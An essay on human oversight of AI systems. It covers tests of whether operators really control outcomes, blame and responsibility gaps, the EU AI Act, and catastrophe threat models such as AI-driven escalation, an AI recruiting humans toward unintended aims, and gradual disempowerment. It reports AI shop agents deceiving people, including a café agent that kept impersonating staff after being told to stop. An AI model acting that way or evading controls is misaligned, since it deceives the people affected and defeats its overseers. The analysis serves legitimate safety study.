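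The choice of errors matters too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have different weaknesses, but a test that uses only wrong valve settings would not show whether operators notice a missing alarm or a better option that the AI left out.

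A high detection rate is good evidence that the operator has independent information and uses it. A low rate has at least two explanations, which testers can separate by giving the operator more time and the original sensor readings. If the operator now finds the errors, the pace of work or the screen caused the misses, and managers or designers chose both. If the operator still misses them, the problem may be a lack of skill.

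A seeded error should never reach a working reactor, a weapon or a patient. If the operator approves the command, the software has to cancel it, and that cancellation can fail, so the most dangerous errors should be seeded only in a simulator. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. Operators whose pay depended on catching seeded errors might concentrate on errors that resemble the seeded ones.

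### Judging before seeing the advice

In another test, operators record their own decision before they see the AI's, and then make a final decision. Suppose an operator's first answer differs from the AI's in 100 cases. If the operator switches to the AI's answer in 95 of them, the AI is settling most of the disagreements. If the operator keeps 60 of the original answers, the operator has much more influence. Comparing the accuracy of the first and final answers shows whether the operator's decisions improved after seeing the AI's.

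Asking operators for an answer before they see the AI's advice distinguishes a careful operator who agrees with the AI from one who approves everything, because only the careful one could reach the same answers without the advice. The first answer has to come from the original evidence, because if the operator reads a summary written by the AI, the AI has already influenced that answer.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined this method with seeded errors. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos unaided and then saw an AI's scores, including 26 in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate. If a score with a planted error were paired with a sound one, choosing between them by the experts' ratings would identify the error about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.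 The result is useful for AI advice, but scoring a video is much less stressful than running a reactor. The researchers had also removed planted errors that the experts could not have checked from the video.

Making operators answer first changes how they work. They may examine evidence they would normally skip, so the test shows what they can do, but not necessarily what they usually do. Answering first also takes too long when someone has only seconds to act, so testers could use recorded cases instead.

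### Changing only the advice

In a simulator, testers can show operators the same situation with different advice. Suppose they randomly set the AI's recommended valve opening to either 50 or 30 percent. If the operators' average choice is 49 percent with the higher recommendation and 31 with the lower, an 18-point difference for a 20-point change in advice, the AI largely determines the setting. If the average falls only from 49 to 46, the operators are relying mostly on something else.

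The reverse test keeps the advice the same and changes the vessel's actual condition. An operator with real control should respond to a visible leak even if the AI continues to recommend 50 percent. Testers can also change the design, by offering three options instead of one or by making the valve open unless somebody objects. If the same operators, with the same AI, then behave very differently, whoever chose the original design had a lot of influence. Waymo could test this by showing trained staff the images from Austin with a differently worded question, and a military could give reviewers the Minab file with and without a recent satellite photo.

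Researchers have run similar experiments with other kinds of decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one by Green and Chen, in which people judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. The survey also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

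Deliberately giving bad advice about a real patient or defendant would be unethical, so these tests need invented or past cases. However, people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of human oversight use artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

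### Replacing the person with automatic approval

Investigators can replay a year of recorded cases with every approval set to "yes" and compare the results with what happened. If the outcomes are the same, the operator's answers made no difference in those cases. Chiodo and colleagues define a real query by whether an answer could change the output, while the replay shows whether the operator's answers did.

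The replay needs a good model of the plant. If the operator refused a recommendation in January, the reactor's later temperatures depend partly on that refusal, so the investigators can't just reuse the recorded readings. The replay can also miss rare events. Even if automatic approval gives the same result in all 1,000 recorded cases, a person's intervention could still be useful in up to about 3 cases in 1,000, which could be reason enough to keep the person if the system is a missile battery.

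Testers can also replace the AI with an older control rule, or the operator with a colleague. If the older rule produces the same valve settings, the newer AI makes little difference. If any trained operator would make the same choices, those choices may depend more on training and procedures than on the individual. Replacing people is harmless in a simulation, but removing the human from a working weapon or medical device could be dangerous or illegal.

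### Stop drills

The EU's AI Act requires that, where appropriate, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check requirements like this. An auditor can go through a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button", or researchers can test whether people notice problems and intervene. The checklist costs little, but a system could pass it without being safe. The tests need money and expertise, and someone has to decide whether to repeat them whenever the software or staff change.

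One of the simpler tests is a stop drill, which checks whether an operator can stop the machine before a fault becomes dangerous. Suppose the operator takes 4 seconds to notice a fault and 2 seconds to press the button, the signal takes half a second to arrive, and the motor takes 3 seconds to stop. If the fault becomes dangerous after 8 seconds, this 9.5-second response leaves the operator with no useful veto, even though the button works. Testers have to measure when the actuator stops moving, because a "stopped" message on the screen proves only that the software sent a command.

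The test should also continue after the machine first stops, because some systems start again, as MCAS did on the original 737 MAX. It should check that the intended safe state is safe, since stopping a cooling valve in the closed position can be dangerous.

A successful drill shows that the operator can stop the machine, but not that they would recognise when to do so. A failed drill is stronger evidence, because an operator who can't stop the machine doesn't control it at that point, whatever authority the company has given them. Engineers can run a full drill during a planned shutdown, or test part of the system while the plant is running. But they can't switch off a patient's only source of insulin for a long test or stop an aircraft's engines with passengers on board.

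### Interpreting the results

Most of these results have more than one possible explanation, so investigators need to combine several tests.

| Who may have control | Observations that favour this answer | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Catches most seeded errors; reaches sound decisions before seeing the advice; responds to changes in the plant when the advice stays the same; can stop the actuator in time | The seeded errors were easy to recognise; the operator was more careful than usual because of the test |
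| The AI | Changes its policy without retraining when the effects of its actions change; operators' choices closely follow changes in its advice; automatic approval gives the same outcomes | Engineers or managers chose the goal or the available options; the operator checks the advice properly and agrees with it |
| The designers or managers | The AI keeps its old policy until engineers retrain it; changing the target, the default, the wording or the staffing changes the outcome, while replacing the operator does not | The replacement operator had the same habits; the change in design also gave the operator new information |
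| No single party | Changing any one party's behaviour makes no difference, but changing two does; or an action needs several parties and each of them uses independent judgement; or the operator and the AI keep adapting to each other | The investigators left an important party out; different parties have control in routine cases and emergencies |

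## Who is answerable when no single part of the system decided?

When several people and machines shape an outcome together, somebody still has to explain it, compensate anyone who was hurt and stop it from happening again. The main views about who should do this can all be applied to one example.

In the chemical plant, a temperature probe sticks at 175 °C while the vessel heats to 190 °C. The AI relies on the probe and recommends closing the cooling valve from 50 percent open to 20 percent. The operator, who is handling several alarms and has no other temperature reading, approves the change after ten seconds. The vessel overheats, and hot vapour released by a safety valve burns a maintenance worker. The engineers had fitted only one probe, the developers had trained the AI on records from years when the probe worked, and the managers had cut the control room to one operator per shift.

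The operator clearly owes an explanation, but owing one is different from deserving blame or having to pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The company might therefore have to compensate the worker even if no individual deserved punishment. Most of the philosophical dispute is about blame.

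### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this would be wrong for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. Society could either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

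Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it is unfair to blame programmers who could not control its choices or a commander who could not predict them, and pointless to blame a machine that cannot suffer punishment. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

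In the example, the developers and the operator could be at fault even though the developers could not have known that the AI would recommend 20 percent that night and the operator could not see why it did. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) summarises an argument by Köhler, Roughley and Sauer that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. A person is negligent if they fail to guard against a risk that a careful person would have foreseen. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they could not predict which one. Probes fail quite often, so engineers who let one probe control the cooling took a foreseeable risk, whatever the AI had learned.

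The critics seem right about this case. A simple formula with no learning would also have closed the valve.

A gap is more plausible if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the plant had three working probes and a year of successful tests, and the AI still cut the cooling because of a pattern in its data that nobody could have anticipated. One can call this an accident, like a lightning strike. But before the plant installed the AI, a person would have made that decision and had to justify it. If nobody can justify it now, something has been lost, even though nobody did anything wrong.

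In practice, people may more often fail to take responsibility because they rely on each other. Imagine that 100 of an AI's 100,000 recommendations are dangerously wrong. The managers accept this because they expect the operators to catch 90 of them. The operators, who have heard that the AI is nearly always right, catch only 10, so 90 dangerous recommendations take effect where the managers expected 10. Neither group knew this, but the managers could have found out by testing the operators with planted errors. For this reason, some philosophers think that harm from AI usually has too many responsible people rather than too few.

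### The moral crumple zone

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

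One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which resembles the example of the stuck probe:

1. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers had planned.
2. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then jammed open, and cooling water drained out.
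3. The backup water supply did not work, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this.
4. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

Over a third of the uranium core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. Newspapers also blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks while the pipe was clogging and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests, and that the control room's design misled the operators.

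If the operators had left the pumps on, the core would probably have suffered much less damage, so they would score high on a test that counts only what would have changed the result. But they were acting sensibly on false information. The chemical plant operator's approval is similar if the stuck probe was the only evidence available. If a second gauge on the wall read 190 and there was time to look at it, the operator would deserve some of the blame. The term "moral crumple zone" describes a mismatch between blame and control, so we need to know how much control the operator had before we can tell whether it fits, as the case of Uber's safety driver showed.

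Giving operators more influence would not necessarily make blame fairer. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more a person and a program interact, the harder it becomes to assign legal responsibility clearly. It is easy to see what an operator did if they clicked "approve" once, but if the operator and the AI had settled on 20 percent after thirty questions and answers, investigators would struggle to separate their contributions. The researchers still want courts to try to separate them, so that the human does not become a scapegoat by default.

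### Meaningful human control

One way to prevent gaps in responsibility and scapegoating is to require enough human control from the start. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a central theme of UN talks the next year. Governments have never agreed on a definition of the phrase.

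Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based theirs on a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A woman who drives to work, but would have stayed at home if she had heard that the bridge was closed, controls her journey in this sense. A sleepwalker who would keep walking whatever anyone said does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and give two necessary conditions:

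- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, and must accept that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

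Both conditions can fail even when a person is present. The plant's managers and engineers care about the safety of maintenance workers, but the AI recommends the same valve opening whether or not someone is standing beside the vent, so it doesn't track that reason. The operator clicks "approve" without knowing that everything depends on one probe. If the engineer who did know has left the company and nobody else understands the danger, tracing fails as well.

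Both conditions can also be met when nobody approves the action. Suppose a separate safety system fully opens the cooling valve whenever two of three probes read above 185 °C. It responds to the danger its designers cared about, and one stuck probe could neither open the valve nor keep it shut. An engineer at the plant knows the system's limits, tests it every month and accepts responsibility for it. Nobody authorises each opening, and requiring an operator to do so might make the plant less safe. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under the theory, control depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, and less on whether they operate it directly.

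This is a better standard than presence, and parts of it can be tested. In a simulator, investigators could place a worker beside the vent and see whether the AI changes its recommendation. It is harder to settle whose reasons count. The managers may want more output, the operator a wider safety margin and the neighbours no chemical releases. A system could track its managers' reasons perfectly while ignoring everyone it might hurt. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of doctors' attitudes to AI, points out that deciding whose moral reasons are relevant means deciding which values the system should follow.

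The tracing condition does not seem to require anyone to explain a particular output, which developers of modern AI often cannot do. An engineer who knows that the program fails when a probe sticks understands something important about it, even without following its calculations. If nobody understands even this much, somebody still chose to connect the program to the valve, and that choice is the obvious place to look for responsibility. Matthias's argument is weakest here, because unpredictability can itself be a reason not to use a machine.

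### Can the whole system be responsible?

Perhaps the search for one responsible person is a mistake, and the system as a whole decided. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, gives a well-known example of this kind of thinking. As an airliner slows to land, the crew must change the shape of its wings at particular speeds, which depend on its weight. They look up the speeds on a card and set small movable markers around the airspeed dial. A pilot then only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker, and nobody needs to keep the numbers in their head. Hutchins argued that the cockpit, made up of the pilots, cards and instruments, does the remembering.

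Hutchins was describing memory, and extending his account to decisions that carry blame takes a further argument, which Christian List and Philip Pettit provide in *Group Agency* (2011). They show that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. For example, a plant might reduce cooling only if the vessel is cool enough and nobody is near the vent, with the AI, the operator and a supervisor voting on each condition separately.

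| | Is the vessel cool enough? | Is the area clear? | Would this party reduce cooling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority votes yes on both questions, so under the rule the plant reduces the cooling. Two of the three parties think it should not, so a direct vote on whether to reduce it would have gone the other way. The decision therefore depends as much on the voting procedure as on any voter. List and Pettit conclude that well-organised groups, such as companies, can be agents with judgements of their own and can bear responsibility for them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List suggests that some AI systems might eventually qualify too. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone else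 has taken on liability for them.

Holding the system responsible does not excuse the people in it. The engineer, the manager and the operator could each claim to be only a part of the system that burned the worker, but responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. If ten people push a car off a cliff, blaming the group does not make any of them innocent, and the same is true of a company and its staff. In the voting example, whoever chose to count the questions separately is answerable for that choice, and the operator is answerable for saying whether the area was clear.

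More practically, a probe, a program, an operator and a motor cannot jointly pay compensation or answer an investigator's questions. The company that owns the equipment and employs the operator can do both. "The system decided" may therefore explain how the worker got hurt, but it does little to identify who should pay or make changes.

Considering the system as a whole is useful for regulators, though. Crootof and colleagues argue that human-machine systems are more than the sum of their parts, so lawmakers should regulate the whole system. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have done this successfully, and draw lessons about technology, staff and organisations. A regulator taking this approach at the chemical plant would look at the number of probes and operators as well as the approval button.

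### Whom people blame

The public does not necessarily assign blame as any of these theories recommend. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about an AI system, Astra, that wrongly classified a hospital patient as low priority. The patient then died. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

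In the first experiment, 260 people read a version in which the nurse was in the loop and had to approve Astra's decisions, on the loop and could only intervene, or out of the loop. Participants gave very similar ratings in the first two cases. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's rating by at least 1.39 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference that large puts the average rating in one group above about 92 percent of the ratings in the other. The ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by at least 0.73 standard deviations. Presumably the blame moved from the nurse to the people who had built and bought the system. The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three versions.

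The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This changed how responsible participants held the IT staff and the board, but made no significant difference to how responsible they held the nurse. Under the theory of meaningful human control, the nurse should usually deserve less blame when the system ignores the relevant reasons and nobody properly understands it. The result for the nurse is instead what Elish's argument would predict, and it fits earlier evidence that observers tend to blame the human even when a machine made the same choice.

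The effect on the IT staff and the board was small, though the researchers call it "pronounced". Leaving aside the effect of the loop arrangement, it accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3 percent in the board's. All the participants read about the same kind of medical error, and people might react differently to an error involving a missile or a valve. The experiments are evidence about whom people blame, which matters for whether they will accept a law, but they cannot show who deserves blame.

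### What the law requires

The most prominent law on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

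These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring and some critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date, reports that by October standards bodies had published one of these standards and were still working on the rest.

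Philosophers and psychologists have asked what an overseer needs to be effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions, which Chiodo and colleagues summarise. These conditions are close to what the EU requires, with one large exception.

| Condition for effective oversight | What the EU rules require | The operator with the stuck probe |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate understanding of the system | The design lets overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Cannot tell that the probe has failed |
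| Self-control to act on one's own judgement | The design helps overseers remain aware of automation bias | Has ten seconds and several other alarms |
| Power to intervene | Overseers can override or stop the system, and have the authority to do so | Can refuse the recommendation |
| Intentions that match the goals of oversight | No direct requirement | May lose a bonus if production slows |

The EU rules say that oversight should aim to prevent harm, but they do not bar employers from punishing the people who carry it out. The opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the law requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. Awareness is also a weak remedy for automation bias, because an operator can understand the bias and still have no way to check 240 recommendations in a shift.

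The law is stricter when AI identifies people remotely from biometric data, as in facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. If each person catches half of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 75 percent. The second person adds much less if the same blurred photograph misleads them both.

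Article 14 at least puts duties on suppliers, which makes it harder to treat the operator as the only person at fault. But it might not cover the valve. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that an AI system meant solely for functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation does not have a safety function. A supplier who sold the valve program purely to save energy could use this to argue that it isn't a safety component, which is the test for whether many industrial systems count as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to the targeting systems used in Gaza or Iran.

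### Can oversight rules do harm?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can make things worse. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise his argument, human oversight generally fails to fix the basic flaws in controversial government algorithms, and it also makes the algorithms look legitimate and shields the agencies and companies behind them from accountability. Crootof and colleagues cite his count of more than forty policies that call for such oversight in the United States.

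Suppose an inspector is about to reject a valve program because 5 percent of its recommendations are dangerous, but allows it when the company promises that an operator will have to approve every recommendation. If the operator catches a tenth of the dangerous ones, 4.5 percent of all recommendations are still dangerous and get through. The operator has made the program slightly safer, but the plant would not be using it without the promise, and the company can now blame the operator for what gets through.

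A required human check can also cause harm directly. When fire broke out in the attic of Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, a detector sent a message to an employee in the monitoring office. Because of the risk of false alarms, fire alarms in France do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm the fire first. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the employee was on his third day and working unsupervised. The message did not give the fire's exact location, and the guard he phoned climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alert. The system contained no AI, but it had a human in the loop, and an automatic call would have been much faster.

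There is still a good case for keeping oversight rules. Without them, a company could remove the operator, the spare gauge and the stop button to save money, and nobody could intervene when something happened that its engineers had not foreseen. One Lion Air crew saved a plane from a fault that the plane's designers had handled badly. Crootof and colleagues count this kind of resilience among the useful roles a human can play. Once Article 14 applies, it could also help an injured worker show that a supplier had failed in a duty.

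Green's objection is strongest against rules that accept a person's presence as proof of oversight. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. A company could do something similar with a valve program. If it had simulated a stuck probe, it would have learned that its operator had no way to notice one, and a second probe would have cost much less than the accident.

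## Could such systems bring about a catastrophe?

The accidents and mistaken strikes described so far killed at most a few hundred people each. A catastrophe would kill millions, or permanently end people's ability to govern themselves. Hybrid systems might cause one if automated forces escalated a conflict before anyone could judge what was happening, if an AI with aims of its own got people and machines to act for it, or if people handed over decisions so gradually that they never chose to give up control. The argument for each scenario rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

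### Escalation too fast to judge

1. Opposing armed forces use automated systems to detect attacks and respond to them.
2. Each side's system reacts to the other's, and between them they answer with more force than they detect.
3. They react too quickly for people to check whether the first alarm was real.
4. Nobody can stop both sides in time.
5. The fighting spreads to weapons that can kill millions.

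Suppose country A's system launches 8 drones for every 10 it detects, and country B's launches 15 for every 10. A's sensors then falsely detect 10 drones. A launches 8, B responds with 12, A with about 10 and B with about 14. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5), so in the tenth exchange B launches about 62 drones. If each reaction takes 15 seconds, the ten exchanges take five minutes. A's programmers chose a restrained rule, and B's may have considered theirs a sensible deterrent. The escalation depends on the two rules together, and neither side knows the other's rule.

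Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Scharre uses this crash in *Army of None* to warn of a "flash war" between hostile armies, which would have no exchange to pause them both.

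The argument for catastrophe depends mostly on the premise that people won't have time to judge, because anyone with enough time and information could stop the chain of events. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

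Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he decided what to tell the people who did. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, he had several minutes to decide and a source of evidence besides the system that raised the alarm. How close the world came to war is uncertain, since his superiors might also have doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. Petrov later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on.

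In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political, with no way to check whether either country complies. It also covers only the final decision, so a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning assembled by AI would count as being in control, but might know as little about the real situation as a plant operator shown a single recommended valve opening.

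AI might also make nuclear decisions safer by identifying false alarms sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. Countries with missile submarines that can survive a first strike don't have to answer a warning immediately. The argument is therefore stronger for drones and air defences, where seconds matter and automation is already common, than for nuclear weapons. But fighting with ordinary weapons could lead to nuclear war, for example if automated drones destroyed a radar also used to detect nuclear missiles.

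### An AI that gets people and machines to act for it

1. An AI comes to pursue an aim that the people responsible for it did not intend.
2. It can pay, persuade or trick people into doing physical work for it, or take control of machinery.
3. It can combine these actions into something that could kill millions or overpower governments.
4. Nobody recognises what it is doing and stops it in time.

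Software can damage machinery. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at harmful speeds while replaying earlier, normal readings to the plant's monitoring system. The operators could have shut the centrifuges down, but the readings on their screens looked normal. People wrote Stuxnet, probably over several years and with a government's resources, and it damaged one type of equipment at one site. The premise that many actions could be combined into a catastrophe is much harder to support, and most of the argument depends on it.

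RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, gives some evidence about whether AI can get people to work for it. The site is meant to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people for jobs that need a body. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites customers to "Give your AI a body." According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), an agent can search for workers by skill, location and price and then book one, while the site holds the payment until the task is complete.

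Most of RentAHuman's customers seem to be people, however. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 job listings found on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman.

| Label on the account that posted the job | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 87% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 9% |
| Other | 31 | 4% |

Users or the platform supply these labels, and nobody can verify them from public data. An agent might post through its owner's account, and a person might pose as an AI for publicity. Even a correct label wouldn't show who wanted the work done. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 jobs were already marked "cancelled", and just under half required physical action.

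In October someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," though a human artist, Peter Weiler, had offered the money. Another job paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did this even though the listing gave no reason. People will evidently do harmless tasks without knowing what they are for, but that doesn't mean they would do the same with dangerous ones.

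### Businesses run by AI

A harmful project would need an AI that could manage people and supplies for months, and experiments have tested this ability in ordinary businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. At first Claudius lost money, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers, in which the shop rarely lost money over a week. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved purchases, and they had to catch the AI's mistakes. It nearly agreed to a contract that a 1958 US law on onion trading forbids, and it tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

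Andon Labs then gave AI agents larger businesses. In April 2026 Luna, an agent based on Claude, received $100,000 and a lease on a San Francisco shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff by phone. It sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that prompt, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The prompt strongly suggested the answer, so it is at least as accurate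 to say that Andon Labs fired the employee with Luna's help. The company has an interest in saying that Luna did it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing.

The shop had not made a profit by August, and the news site SFGate found no customers there on a September visit, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has not made a profit either. Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, but also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Andon Labs employee who thought Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in the model's working memory. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm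 Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that the café had lost 93.8 percent of its starting money by June. In November it still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

The agents in these experiments probably couldn't have run a large secret project, but the results are weaker evidence about AI in general. A harmful project wouldn't need customers, so the poor sales matter less than the forgotten orders and policies. Better record-keeping tools seem to have helped Claudius, and newer models may forget less. The experiments also took place in the open, with staff whom Andon Labs employed and protected.

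The café is also a small example of an AI disobeying its owners. Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to alcohol licensing officials because it expected a human name to get a faster reply. After somebody told it to stop, it impersonated another employee, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona was still pursuing the goal its owners had given it, but by means they had forbidden. This is some evidence that AI systems can ignore limits that people set, but not that they form plans against humanity.

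### Gradual disempowerment

The previous argument needs an AI with unintended aims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these systems need people's work and cooperation.
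2. AI will replace much of that work, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. As these systems need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others. Companies with more economic power can shape the laws that regulate them, for example.
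6. People could eventually become unable to influence what happens or even to secure what they need to survive.

One example is a government that wants to suppress protests. Today it needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to attack their neighbours. If AI controlled the weapons and surveillance, the government would no longer need human agreement. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to fear the public.

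The change could be hard to notice at a single workplace. Suppose an AI recommends how to balance a country's power grid, and at first engineers check each recommendation. Once the AI proves better than the engineers, the company lets it act unless somebody objects. Later the company employs fewer engineers, and by the tenth year nobody on staff has ever balanced the grid by hand. The chief engineer still has the same title and the same right to overrule the AI. Each step makes electricity cheaper or more reliable, and nobody ever proposes giving up control.

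The argument relies most on the claim that people will lose influence when institutions no longer need their work. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and often respond less to them. But Norway has a lot of oil money and remains a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already well established. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work but do vote. Laws and customs can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. These examples are only partly reassuring, because in both cases people still staff the army, the courts and the tax office.

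The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is. The early steps seem plausible, since companies already have good reasons to delegate decisions to AI. It is much less clear that voters and governments would let the process continue until they could no longer reverse it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should voluntarily hand over decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported on the argument on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her sources described a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing is irrational or even unethical. They compare the handover to self-driving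 cars, which they think should replace human drivers once evidence shows the cars are safer.

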